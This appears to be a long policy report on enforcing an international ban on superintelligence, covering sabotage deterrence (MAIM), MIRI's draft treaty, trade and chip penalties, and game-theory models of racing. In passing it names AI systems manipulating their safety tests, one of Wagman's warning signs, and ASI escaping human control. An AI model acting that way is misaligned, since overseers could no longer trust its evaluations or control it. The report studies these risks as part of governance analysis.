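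Intelligence could convince the American president that China was cheating, but publishing it might expose an agent or an intercepted channel. If it stayed secret, other countries would have to take Washington's word that attacking a nuclear power was necessary.

### Would a nuclear power keep its promise not to retaliate?

If the United States bombed a Chinese data centre under Article XII, the treaty would forbid China to retaliate. A Chinese government that had been building ASI would already have broken the most important promise in the agreement, and it is hard to see why it would honour this one. An innocent government would be even angrier. The promise not to retaliate might still bind it, because credible evidence can be wrong, but its leaders would have to tell their public and armed forces that a foreign power had bombed the country by mistake and that they would do nothing.

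China could also deny that the promise applied, because it covers only "measured" attacks that meet Article XII's conditions. Only the Council could settle the dispute, and either country could block a verdict. The draft bases Article XII on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, but stretches that right to cover attacks made before any ASI exists. China could cite Article 51 to justify retaliating, and would have a stronger case, because Article 51 refers to a state that has suffered an armed attack.

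The promise might still be useful because other members would agree not to punish the attacker, which could keep a clash between two countries from drawing in their allies. It might also give the government that was attacked a respectable reason to hold back if it wanted to avoid a wider war. Yudkowsky's position doesn't depend on the promise, since he accepts in the TIME article that the target may retaliate with nuclear weapons.

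MIRI describes the agreement as a way to avoid war by giving frightened governments something else to try first. The drafters hope the deadlines for settling disputes are short enough that countries will wait for a ruling before attacking. But they concede that "no agreement can prevent a party from taking protective actions" it considers necessary for its safety. If the Council were deadlocked, each power would again have to guess whether the other would fight. This closely resembles the arrangement Katzke and Futerman describe, although a written definition of a breach would make misunderstanding less likely.

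### Where the treaty would have real force

The same provisions are far stronger against weaker countries. In a post on states outside the agreement, MIRI describes a sequence from sanctions to cyberattacks to seizing or disabling hardware, and the target couldn't veto any of it. The coalition could also cut off the supply of chips. American companies design most advanced AI chips, Taiwan's TSMC makes nearly all of them, and only ASML in the Netherlands makes the machines that etch the finest circuits. MIRI argues that if the United States, China and their close allies all took part, an outsider would find it virtually impossible to make such chips, and its existing chips would wear out. Countries that joined could use the coalition's computers for permitted work.

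MIRI models this treatment on the handling of Iran and North Korea, and both cases show that pressure alone can fail. The drafters note that sanctions did not persuade North Korea to give up its bomb. An AI programme may be easier to stop by cutting off supplies, since North Korea could make its own plutonium but not advanced chips. Cutting off chips would work less well if researchers found ways to build dangerous AI with much less hardware, which is why the draft also restricts research.

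Control over supply restrains the two leading powers much less, because they would already have many chips on their own territory. The same post concedes that countries with their own hardware may abandon the agreement and join the race if they aren't sure they can stop somebody else's project. Either power would face that choice if it caught the other cheating. A reader commenting on *The Coalition* hoped that the two powers would act together to keep the technology from everyone further behind, and thought this much less risky than fighting each other over it.

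The draft mentions one device that could work against the two powers themselves. To make withdrawal harder, American and Chinese officials could install killswitches in the monitored clusters, so that each country could permanently shut down the other's chips. The draft does not adopt the idea because it keeps to what it calls "minimal deterrence methods". A killswitch would let a government stop a breach at a declared site without firing a missile, so a country tempted to cheat would have less reason to doubt that the other would act. But each country would have to trust the other not to switch off its data centres in an unrelated quarrel, and a hidden cluster would have no switch.

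## The view that threatened sabotage deters with or without a treaty

A government that wants to stop a rival's AI project has options short of an airstrike. It can steal plans, spoil a training run or cut the power to a data centre. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang argue that great powers would use such means against any bid for AI dominance. Each power would then hold back because it expected the others to wreck its project. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). It needs no treaty, and they believe it is already in effect.

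### Why a rival would act, and how

The argument begins much like Katzke and Futerman's, with the claim that rivals have reason to stop an ASI project whether or not its owner keeps control of it. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models the race mathematically. In its model, the follower is left with almost nothing if the leader succeeds, and suffers the same catastrophe as the leader if the leader's AI escapes control.

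Governments could act on this fear even if it were mistaken. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) points out that foreign governments might fear for their countries' survival even though a decisive advantage over a nuclear power would be technically very hard to achieve.

It is unclear whether Chinese leaders fear superintelligence enough to attack American AI projects. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics, assumes that Chinese security analysts understand the stakes as well as American ones. But when Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, wrote about the dangers of AI in September 2026, his first worry was social stability and his second was cyber threats. He did not mention human extinction, as *AI Armageddon Looks Different From China* (Thorbecke, 2026) points out. He also wrote that American AI seriously endangers Chinese infrastructure,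 according to *We're all going to die?* (Gunitsky, 2026). Those worries would justify spying on American laboratories and preparing cyberattacks, but they don't show that Beijing would risk a missile strike.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang describe an escalation ladder of possible responses. A state would begin by spying on the project. It could then sabotage the project quietly, so that training went badly or equipment kept failing. If that didn't work, it could openly attack the data centre or its power supply, first with cyberattacks and then with conventional weapons. The last step is wider hostilities, including threats to things unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and his co-authors expect that missiles would probably be unnecessary.

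They call MAIM the "default regime" because large AI projects are exposed. A leading data centre is too big and too hot to hide, and nobody can reliably defend one above ground against hypersonic missiles. Building one underground would take three to five times as long and push the cost into the hundreds of billions of dollars. Hendrycks and Khoja add that security at most AI companies is lax, and that spy agencies and military hackers routinely prepare to disrupt rivals' technology.

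### A forecast and a recommendation

MAIM is both a forecast that states will sabotage AI projects that threaten them and advice on making the resulting standoff stable. The forecast could come true without the threat deterring anyone, for example if China kept damaging an American project and the Americans kept repairing it.

David Abecassis describes something like this in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay that gives his own views, not necessarily MIRI's. In tabletop exercises, where players act as governments, the American and Chinese teams have often secretly sabotaged each other's AI projects. Both sides then continued developing AI, but more slowly. Abecassis had not yet seen spying, cyberattacks or even strikes halt AI development in a game. He admits the sample is small, and players in a game risk nothing, but these exercises are some of the only evidence on how people behave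 in a MAIM standoff.

He also asks why, apart from export controls, no threats or sabotage aimed at stopping AI progress were yet visible. Successful covert sabotage might leave no public trace, though, and in early 2025 no government was obviously trying to build ASI. Delaney's *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence* breaks the theory into three claims, each of which can be doubted separately.

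The authors' advice is meant to keep rivals from stumbling into a larger conflict:

- Rivals explain their escalation ladders to each other, so that nobody mistakes a cyberattack on a data centre for the opening of a general war.
- They improve their cyberattacks, so that they have less need of missiles.
- They build large data centres far from cities, as the superpowers did with missile silos, so that a strike would kill fewer people.
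- They distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary AI services and use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections. AI systems might carry out some of these, reporting whether a site complies without revealing its secrets.
- They stop the smuggling of AI chips to terrorists and reckless regimes, who may not respond to threats.
- They refrain from burying or shielding their data centres against attack.

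The last item copies the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their defences against each other's missiles so that neither could hope to strike first and escape retaliation. It may also be the hardest to win support for, because a president would have to deliberately leave the country's most valuable computers open to Chinese attack and persuade the companies that own them to agree. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, has nearly the opposite aim of deterring hostile acts against American AI assets. It warns that publicly naming such assets as strategic targets could advertise how vulnerable they are.

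*Superintelligence Strategy* also recommends that AI companies protect their models from terrorists. For the threat of sabotage to remain credible, security would have to keep out terrorists and other criminals but not foreign governments. That may be possible, since governments have far better hackers, but it would be difficult to maintain as defences improved. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, only the threat of missiles would remain, and the standoff would become dangerously unstable.

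### How far the nuclear comparison goes

The name MAIM echoes mutual assured destruction (MAD), in which each nuclear power can destroy the other even after suffering a first strike, but the two work quite differently.

| | MAD | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| What does a state threaten? | To destroy the attacker's country | To disable an AI project, with wider attacks as a last resort |
| Which act does it want to deter? | A nuclear attack | A bid for dominance through ASI |
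| When would it carry out the threat? | After the attack | Before the project succeeds |
| How does the threat deter? | By punishing an attack | Mainly by preventing an acquisition |
| What must stay intact? | Enough weapons to strike back | The ability to reach the rival's project |

Timing matters most because, as in Katzke and Futerman's argument, any response has to come before the ASI is finished. A government deciding whether to sabotage an AI project has to judge how close the project is to ASI, which nobody has ever built, whereas everyone would know if a nuclear attack had happened.

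*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* gives a formula for when a nuclear first strike would be worth attempting. Let π be the chance that the strike destroys the enemy's arsenal, D the damage from retaliation if it doesn't, and I the cost of the attempt. The smallest prize that would justify the attack is

V* = (I + (1 − π) × D) / π.

With I = 10, D = 1,000 and π = 0.1, the prize would have to be worth at least 9,100. The formula can also describe an ASI project under threat of sabotage, if π is the chance that the project survives. If π is again 0.1 but rivals only wreck the project, D is zero and the prize has to be worth only 100, ten times what the project costs. A government that expected ASI to make it supreme would value the prize at far more than that. Sabotage alone is therefore a much weaker deterrent than nuclear retaliation, even when it nearly always works.

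Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney argue in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* (2025) that MAIM lacks features that make MAD work, such as near-certain retaliation. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAD is the wrong standard. They see MAIM as pre-emption, more like American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme than MAD. They say it only has to hold for some years, until states can move to something they can verify, and that the risk of sabotage can deter even if the victim never learns who was responsible.

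Sabotage can deter a government only if that government at least suspects it. *Superintelligence Strategy* counts it as an advantage that training runs often fail for other reasons, since this makes sabotage easier to hide. That argument is only partly convincing, because engineers who blame a bug will fix it and start again, and their government will have learned nothing about its rival's resolve.

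### Seven conditions for deterrence

Abecassis thinks MAIM is right that states won't sit by while a rival builds ASI, but doubts that it would deter them. Drawing on work by Michael Mazarr, a deterrence scholar at the RAND Corporation, he lists seven conditions that a deterrent has to meet:

1. Nobody can take the unwanted action without crossing the red line.
2. The deterring state can monitor the red line.
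3. It can communicate the red line clearly.
4. Its ability to carry out the threat is credible.
5. Its will to do so is credible.
6. The threatened cost outweighs what the other side stands to gain.
7. The other side responds to costs and benefits.

Abecassis considers the first three MAIM's biggest weakness. Hendrycks has suggested drawing a red line at an "intelligence recursion", in which thousands of AIs do AI research without human help. He expects this to take months and to be visible from outside. Abecassis replies that others think it could go too fast for anyone to respond, and that waiting for it means reacting at the last possible moment. A state could also approach the line in small steps, none of which would seem to justify an attack. Rendall and colleagues suggest that AI coding agents may already have brought the early stages of self-reinforcing AI progress, which shows how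 hard it would be to tell when the line had been crossed.

Even developers struggle to predict what their next model will be able to do, and they can improve a model considerably after its main training. A foreign government would have to judge these capabilities through spies. Abecassis points out that using the threat of sabotage to make rivals accept inspections is circular, because a state can't credibly threaten to punish a violation that it could only see with those inspections. Jason Ross Arnold makes a related objection about visibility in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*.

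Hendrycks and Khoja reply that in most forecasts a recursion takes months or years to produce ASI, and that red lines don't have to be exact. They note that no country has brought down the American power grid with a cyberattack, although the United States has never said precisely what would provoke a nuclear response. The comparison is imperfect because everyone would notice a national blackout, leaving only Washington's reaction uncertain, whereas outsiders might not know that anything had happened in automated AI research.

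On the fourth condition, Abecassis argues that sabotage would mostly cause delay. Developers watch training closely and can go back to an earlier copy of a model. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. AI chips may be spread across many sites and companies, and operators could switch off equipment to contain an attack. Missile strikes would also have to hit many sites, and using missiles openly would raise doubts about the fifth condition, will.

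This makes the sixth condition hard to meet. A delay may not deter a government that expects to win permanent supremacy, so the threat would have to include attacks on other targets. MAIM would then rely on punishment, which Abecassis considers more dangerous than denial. He is more hopeful about the seventh condition, because cautious leaders might avoid a project with a high chance of failure even if the average payoff favoured it. But fear of coming second could also make leaders reckless.

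His main remedy is to draw the red line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power needed for leading AI systems. Outsiders can monitor these more easily, and an attack would come early enough to matter. The drawback is losing or postponing some of the benefits of advanced AI. The theory's aim would also change, from having rivals police the most dangerous stage of advanced AI development to having them prevent that development altogether. MIRI's draft treaty, published seven months later, takes much the same approach.

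Hendrycks and Khoja leave room for earlier red lines if a recursion proves too close to ASI. They also argue that MAIM could be useful even against a government determined to race. Repeated sabotage would show that government its rivals' resolve and force it to spend research money on protection. Those are benefits in a race, but a treaty against ASI has still failed if the violator builds ASI later than it would have without the sabotage.

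### What sabotage would add to a treaty

*Superintelligence Strategy* treats formal agreements as useful but not essential. It argues that deterrence can begin as soon as rivals recognise their situation, without long negotiations. It also recommends formal understandings against fortifying data centres, and says verification and a joint off-switch would make the standoff more stable. It argues against letting the standoff last for decades, and suggests that greater openness could eventually let states develop more capable AI safely. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who favour deterrence over racing, also expect it to slow AI down rather than stop it permanently. A treaty meant to keep ASI from ever being built would therefore need the threat of sabotage to achieve more than these advocates say it can.

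Hendrycks and Khoja think wary rivals would not voluntarily halt development unless they could detect and stop violations. Their approach starts with the ability to sabotage, which they hope will lead to a treaty, whereas MIRI's drafters write a treaty first and add permission to use force.

A treaty would solve some of MAIM's problems. It could settle the red line in advance and provide for inspections that countries would otherwise have to demand by threats. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND call threats of sabotage "unilateral and coercive", but that complaint would be weaker if the target had signed an agreement permitting the response. The delay caused by sabotage would also be more useful under a treaty. If only one country is cheating, a six-month delay gives the others time to negotiate or cut off its chip supply, while in an open race sabotage may slow everyone equally.

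Sabotage gives Katzke and Futerman's argument a more believable threat than war does. A government might well doubt that its rival would start a war over a data centre, but it would have less reason to doubt that the rival would try to hack the centre.

But the sabotage threatened under MAIM is itself direct intervention. MAIM therefore supports the claim that a treaty could hold without anyone carrying out an attack, but not the claim that fear would be enough if nobody had prepared one.

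The threat of sabotage may also deter largely because states fear that sabotage will lead to war. In the earlier example, a successful breach was worth 10, a wrecked project −2 and a war −40. Suppose a cheating state sees an 80% chance of timely detection and a 95% chance that its rivals will then respond with sabotage. If sabotage always works and never leads to war, the state faces a 76% chance of losing its project, but it would take about 83% to deter it, so it cheats. If each act of sabotage has a little more than a 3% chance of growing into a war, the state does better by not cheating.

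If sabotage stops the project only half the time, as Abecassis's doubts suggest it might, the chance of war has to rise to about 16% to deter the state.

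## The view that inspection and economic penalties must do the work

Most breaches of a treaty on ASI would be too small to go to war over. A company might register a cluster of chips two months late, or train a model slightly above the limit. If such breaches carry no penalty, a government can commit one after another until it is close to the breakout point.

Suppose a state would gain 0.5 from a small breach, such as filing a form late, and lose 40 in a war. By the earlier arithmetic, a 1.3% chance of war would deter it, but nobody would expect even that much risk of war over a late form. If the state would instead lose 2 through a trade penalty and keep its gain from the breach, the penalty would deter it once the chance of incurring it passed 0.5/2, or 25%. Governments impose such penalties all the time, so a 25% chance is easy to believe. In MIRI's draft agreement, sanctions are a step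 toward using force. Other writers would rely mainly on such penalties to deter breaches.

### Brakes that need no trust

Shlomit Wagman used to head Israel's authority against money laundering. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, argues that the two governments should negotiate when to brake, because they will never agree on how fast AI should move. They don't have to share views on censorship or military use, only a wish to avoid catastrophe. They would agree in advance on warning signs such as these:

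- AI does a fast-growing share of AI research by itself.
- AI systems make increasingly sophisticated attempts to manipulate their safety tests.
- Models move sharply towards dangerous biological or cyber abilities.
- A developer's use of computing power jumps unusually.
- Developers adopt methods that leave people much less able to see what the AI is doing.

If the signs showed danger outpacing safeguards, developers would slow or pause specified kinds of work. Wagman accepts that perfect verification is impossible and wants cheating to be detectable and costly enough that complying is the rational choice.

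Unless the governments replace words like "fast-growing" and "sharply" with numbers beforehand, each will argue that its own developers haven't reached the threshold. Most of the signs would also appear first inside the company that had a reason to hide them.

An earlier article, Wagman's *I helped design the system that brought down ISIS financing* (2026), says more about penalties. Its model is the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets international standards against money laundering. Independent panels from government and industry would judge whether countries and companies met agreed criteria. Those that did would gain market access and cooperation, while the rest would face rising costs. Wagman prefers this model to the nuclear comparison because private companies build AI on commercial infrastructure, whereas states built nuclear weapons at identifiable sites.

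FATF shows how such a penalty can start and stop. Countries review one another, and FATF can put one with serious gaps on a public "grey list", with an agreed plan for fixing them. Foreign banks then treat its transactions as riskier. The country leaves the list once it has carried out the plan and assessors have visited to confirm this. It has a reason to comply because it knows in advance what will end the penalty. But countries often stay on the list for two years or more, and an ASI project might be finished by then.

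*Soft Law, Hard Consequences* (Bello, 2026) explains that FATF's standards shape national laws even though they aren't legally binding. It also describes uneven enforcement, which it blames on politics. Enforcement is hardest against great powers. FATF suspended Russia's membership in 2023 but did not then put Russia on either of its lists. *Weak US AML rules leave financial system vulnerable to criminals* (Appel, 3 December 2026) reported that FATF and two other bodies had found the United States falling short. FATF seems unlikely to tell the world's banks to be wary of the United States, because they depend on the dollar.

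The Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, has proposed an AI body with similar peer review and market consequences for members that break the rules. Each state's votes would depend largely on how many leading AI companies it had. The United States and China would therefore have the most say over penalties against themselves.

### Throttling China into a deal

Wagman is mainly concerned with making an agreement hold, while Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib ask how to get China to sign one. They write about pacing, which *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines as moderating when AI above a given level of capability arrives. Pacing is a more modest aim than a ban on ASI.

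Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue in *How to Make an AI Deal With China: Trade Throttling for Pacing* that China will refuse a pacing deal that keeps it permanently in second place. They conclude that the United States must be prepared to threaten economic pressure, which they call "throttling", to bring about a deal that binds both countries.

Second place would be unacceptable because, if both countries stop where they are, the United States will still be ahead when the pause ends. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between a leader and a follower six months behind. In one case, the follower cheats from the first day of a 36-month pause and overtakes the waiting leader. The leader is still the first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, less than four months after it restarts.

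Chinese officials have already shown this suspicion. In a September essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down and asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips or chipmaking equipment. Beijing called his plan a Cold War script (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). In Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* (2026), the columnist describes reminding a counterpart in Beijing that the superpowers had eventually coordinated on nuclear weapons, to which the counterpart replied, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union."

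The natural things to restrict are advanced chips, the machines that make them, and computing power rented in foreign data centres, because China can't easily replace them. The restrictions work as a threat only if Washington lifts them when China complies. If Washington kept the bans in place whatever China did, Beijing would gain nothing by signing and lose nothing more by cheating. Restoring supply in stages, as inspectors confirmed each commitment, would keep some of the reward in reserve.

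Using chips as a reward has a drawback, though, because they keep working after the buyer breaks the deal. In Gan's model, the follower needs 12 months to catch up with a leader that has stopped. If the follower has as much computing power as the leader, it needs only 4.4 months, and deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. Each shipment sent to reward China for complying would also make a later breach more tempting.

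### The threat to start racing again

Under Gan's own penalty, which doesn't depend on trade, a country that catches the other advancing in secret resumes its own AI development. In the model's illustrative payoffs, each country gets 2.5 if both keep the pause and 1.0 in an open race. If one advances in secret and the other doesn't respond, the country that cheats gets 3.2 and the one that waits gets 0.6.

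Let q be the chance that the honest country finds out in time to respond. Cheating is then worth q × 1.0 + (1 − q) × 3.2, which is less than 2.5 when

q > 0.7/2.2, or about 32%.

The threat to race is credible because the honest country values racing at 1.0 and waiting at 0.6. Carrying out the threat requires no military strike or lost trade. A 32% chance of being caught is enough to deter cheating, but a government that cheated anyway would succeed about two times in three.

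These figures assume that the two countries are equally likely to win the race. If China instead expects only a one-in-four chance, keeping the pause is worth 1.6 to it and racing is worth 0.4, so the chance of timely detection must rise to about 57%. China would also no longer gain by restarting if it caught the United States cheating, because waiting would still be worth 0.6, more than racing. The United States would therefore have little to fear from breaking the agreement. Goldstein and Salib's point about second place thus applies to keeping a deal as well as to signing one.

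Inspection and penalties may also be too slow. Gan assumes that the computing power available to each country doubles every six months, even during a pause. A follower that began cheating at the start of the pause would need 12 months to catch up. It would need 8.6 months if it began a year later, and 5.7 months if it began after two years. Detection, a decision and the penalty's effects all have to come within that time. A trade penalty that takes six months to hurt leaves six months for detection and a decision at the start of the pause, and none after two years.

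Faster detection costs more, and in Gan's example the countries would stop finding it worthwhile after about 19 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends that to almost 32 months, while doubling it rules out an agreement from the start. These figures come from an invented scenario, but if computing power keeps growing, any penalty will require increasingly fast and expensive detection.

### Chips, and benefits that a government can switch off

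Controlling the supply of chips could slow that growth. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published a proposal called Plan A. Under it, the United States and China would pause AI development in 2035, at about the level of top human experts, and restart in 2040. They would jointly control the supply of new chips and establish where all existing ones are, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*. The planners think China might accept because it is losing the race, and an enforced tie would be much better for it than second place.

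AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* suggests finer export controls, with Washington tying the quality of exported chips to the performance of China's own. A treaty could similarly tie the quality of the chips a country may buy to how well it complies. But the article's proposal is meant to maintain a fixed American advantage, which Goldstein and Salib expect China to reject.

A government can withdraw foreign access to an AI model more easily than it can withdraw chips. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, then the most powerful model in the world, on a Tuesday in June 2026. By Friday it was offline because the US Commerce Department had restricted foreign access (Schneider 2026, *Emergency Pod*). The order also cut off Canadians, so a treaty would need a more targeted restriction.

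| Penalty | What would trigger it | What would end it | When it would start to hurt |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rival restarts AI development, as in Gan | Proof of a secret advance | A new agreement | As soon as the rival can restart |
| Lost market access, as in Wagman | An expert panel's finding | A later finding that the country complies | After months or years |
| Less chip supply | An export order, or a joint decision under Plan A | New licences or shipments | When the country needs new chips |
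| No access to foreign models or rented computing | An order from the supplier's government | Withdrawal of the order | Within days |

Someone still has to decide whether a trigger has occurred. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critical essay on Plan A, objects that the plan details how to make computing power visible but has no decision procedures. Without such procedures, two governments could agree on every fact and still argue about whether to stop the shipments.

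Withholding chips also becomes a weaker penalty as China makes more of its own and discourages its companies from buying American ones. China's drive for self-sufficiency is older than the American export controls (Carnegie Endowment, 2025), but Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future* argues that the controls of October 2022 greatly accelerated it. By autumn 2025 Chinese regulators were telling companies not to buy Nvidia's chips, according to ChinaFile's *Chips and Soybeans*. When President Trump approved sales of better Nvidia chips that December, Beijing reportedly planned to limit purchases (FDD, *Rolling Back Export Controls, U.S. Offers China Powerful AI Chips*, 2025).

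Chipmaking machines may be a longer-lasting source of pressure. An analyst in Inside Retail's *Inside China's expanding economic toolkit targeting the US* says export controls still keep some of the most advanced ones out of China. But Enodo Economics' *Everyone Is Watching the Wrong AI Race* (2026) cites an expert who reports seeing a Chinese-built immersion machine, which is about one generation behind the best. This is a single report from an anonymous source, but a treaty meant to last for decades should probably assume that China will catch up.

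China can also respond with its own penalties. In October 2025 Washington suspended a rule extending its export bans to subsidiaries of blacklisted Chinese firms, and Beijing paused its limits on exports of rare earths, metals that many industries need. TBPN Digest's *Former NSC official Chris McGuire on the US-China tech freeze* (2025) calls this a "freeze-for-freeze". It shows that economic pressure, unlike an airstrike, is easy to reverse, and that the government imposing it may back down. A commentary from Tsinghua CISS, a Chinese research centre, warns that reciprocal restrictions could undermine the AI dialogue.

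American policy also makes the threat less convincing. In August 2025 the administration let Nvidia and AMD resume some chip sales to China in return for 15% of the revenue, as Bauerle Danzman (2026) describes in *A Strategy of Extraction*. A government that sells exemptions from its export controls will struggle to persuade others that it would carry out the threat if a treaty were breached.

### What economic penalties leave to the fear of war

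A trade penalty is much less likely to work when the cheat is close to ASI. If the project keeps running, the penalty must cost the cheat more than the project is worth. With a gain of 10, a penalty of 2 fails even if everyone regards it as certain. A threat to impose the largest economic measures might still be believable at that stage. McFaul (2026), in *How To Manage Tech Competition with China*, puts the cost to the United States of a sharp break with the Chinese economy at more than $1 trillion in sales over ten years. A government that feared for its survival would pay about $100 billion a year without much hesitation. But losing the American market might not stop a Chinese government that expected to become supreme.

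Penalties could also help by slowing the project down. In Gan's model, cutting the follower's own research or its access to the leader's ideas lengthens the time the follower needs to catch up. The honest country can use that time to restart its own work. This penalty relies on the fear of another race, and Katzke and Futerman think a race could lead to war.

Supply controls depend more directly on the fear of war. A country cut off from Taiwan's chips could try to seize the factories, and the prospect of fighting the United States helps deter that.

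Plan A doesn't rely on trade alone either. Its "mutually assured compute destruction" would place each country's newest computers where the other could reach them if the deal collapsed. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, describes this as a version of MAIM. Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* reports that the planners still put the chance of collapse or serious impairment within ten years at roughly 48%.

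## Whether a state would want to break the treaty

The more a government would gain by cheating (G in the earlier calculation), the more frightening a threat has to be to deter it. Game-theory models show which beliefs G depends on, and public statements give some idea of what American and Chinese leaders believe.

### A model of racing and pausing

In May 2026 Roussel and colleagues published a model of when a purely self-interested state would agree to pause. (Two of the seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence.) Two states each choose whether to race to ASI or to pause. A state that gets there first and keeps control has a "safe win", worth 1. The outcome depends on five quantities:

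- The capability gap, Δ, is the leader's head start. It is 0 when the two states are level.
- The winner's advantage, W, runs from 0 to 1. A state that loses the race safely gets 1 − W, so at W = 1 the loser gets nothing.
- The cost of losing control, C, falls on both states, whichever of them built the ASI. If C is 3, the disaster is three times as bad as a safe win is good.
- Technological uncertainty, σ, reflects how little anyone knows about what it takes to build ASI. When σ is low, even a small lead almost guarantees victory.
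- The safety level, s, is the chance that the winner keeps control. It is 1 for a state that pauses and 0.85 for one that races.

The paper's 15% risk from racing is an assumption based on surveys of AI researchers, in which 38% to 51% saw at least a 10% chance of a disaster on this scale.

If both states make the same choice, the leader wins with probability

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ/σ)),

which is one half when they are level. A state that races against a paused rival gets a boost, B = (1 − s)/σ, because it skips precautions that slow the rival down. Let Q be the chance that the rival wins when both make the same choice. A state will then join a mutual pause if

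C ≥ W/(1 − s) × (1 − e^(−B)) × Q − 1,

and it will pause even while its rival races if

C ≥ sW/(1 − s) × (e^B − 1) × Q − 1.

Take two level states with W = 1 and σ = 0.1, so that B is 1.5 and Q is 0.5. The first condition becomes C ≥ 6.67 × 0.777 × 0.5 − 1, or about 1.6. The second becomes C ≥ 5.67 × 3.48 × 0.5 − 1, or about 8.9. These two thresholds separate three of the four "worlds" that Roussel and colleagues describe:

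- Preemption, with C below 1.6. Each state races whatever the other does, although both would be better off pausing.
- Trust, with C between 1.6 and 8.9. Each state pauses only if it expects the other to pause.
- Safe Harmony, with C above 8.9. Each state pauses whatever the other does.

In the fourth world, Subversion, the leader pauses and the follower races to overtake it. This cannot happen between equals. With these settings it appears once the gap exceeds about 0.13, as the formulas show when applied to three different gaps:

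| Capability gap | Both race | Each pauses if the other does | Leader pauses, follower races | Both pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | C below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | Never | Above 8.9 |
| 0.1 | C below 2.8 | 2.8 to 4.3 | Never | Above 4.3 |
| 0.2 | C below 1.4 | Never | 1.4 to 3.6 | Above 3.6 |

At a gap of 0.1, the leader would join a mutual pause once C reached about 0.4, but the follower would join only from about 2.8. The follower has much more to gain by cheating, because racing against a paused rival raises its chance of winning from 27% to 62%, while the leader's rises only from 73% to 92%. But a gap can also make a mutual pause easier to reach. If C is 5, two level states might still race out of mutual suspicion. With a gap of 0.1, the leader is worried enough to pause whatever the follower does, and the follower then prefers to pause too.

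The Trust world is Katzke and Futerman's trust dilemma, but it can demand far more trust than they suggest. If C is 3 and the states are level, the payoffs are:

| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| State pauses | 0.50 | −0.19 |
| State races | 0.33 | −0.03 |

Here, a state should pause only if it thinks there is at least a 48% chance that its rival will pause too. The threshold in Katzke and Futerman (2024) was 11%.

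A smaller prize makes restraint easier. If W falls to 0.7, level states can sustain a mutual pause from C = 0.8. Below a W of about 0.39, neither would race against a paused rival even if C were zero, because the 15% chance of losing the prize would deter it. There are serious arguments for a lower W. Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even against an ASI, and others who expect spies to erase any lead quickly. Doubling σ to 0.2 also lowers the first threshold to about 0.8, since a state that isn't sure it can win has less reason to run the risk.

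### Adding a cost of conflict

Roussel and colleagues leave out the possibility that racing starts a war. The following calculation adds it through a simple extension of their model and is not one of their results.

In the earlier example of two level states with W = 1, C is zero if neither worries about losing control beyond losing the prize. Pausing alongside a paused rival is then worth 0.5 to each. Racing alone is worth about 0.695, because it gives a state an 82% chance of getting there first and an 85% chance of then keeping control. The temptation is the difference, 0.195. An expected loss from conflict of about 0.2, a fifth of the value of a safe win, would therefore stop a state from racing against a paused rival even if it had no fear of a disaster.

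In the earlier notation, the condition is d × r × L > 0.195. If a war is four times as bad as a safe win is good, the chance of conflict has to exceed about 5%. With a 0.4 chance of timely detection, a government would be deterred if it saw about a 12% chance of a forceful response. The first example in the opening calculation had the same ratio of loss to gain but required more than 50%, because in that example a breach was certain to succeed and the treaty was worth nothing.

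An expected conflict cost of 0.2 is only just enough to deter a state that is sure its rival has paused. If only a rival that had kept the treaty would fight over a breach, a state facing that cost would keep the treaty only if it were about 98% sure that its rival was complying, because pausing alone is so much worse than racing together. Doubling the cost to 0.4 lowers the required confidence to about 54%.

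States would also give up less under the pause in the model than under a treaty against ASI. The pause is a temporary halt for safety, after which one of the two states still wins, so evenly matched states each keep an even chance of supremacy. Under a lasting ban, neither wins, and a state that cheated alone would have no competitor and an 85% chance of a safe win. If that government values a world without ASI at 0.5, the expected loss from conflict has to exceed 0.35 to deter it from cheating. If it values such a world at only 0.25, the expected loss has to exceed 0.6.

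All these figures assume that somebody would notice the breach in time and be willing to fight. The model does not explain why the paused state would start a war that would hurt it too.

### Why RAND found a prisoner's dilemma

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) reach a conclusion that sounds much gloomier in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*. Their RAND report is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can replace human thinking on most or all tasks of economic or military importance. In their model, two identical countries each choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that gives less priority to reducing risk. Exactly one of them will develop AGI. That country gets A and the other gets B. If only one accelerates, the other still develops AGI with probability x, which is below one half. If either accelerates, both lose c.

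A country that accelerates alone improves its chance of coming first from 0.5 to 1 − x. It is therefore tempted whenever

(0.5 − x) × (A − B) > c.

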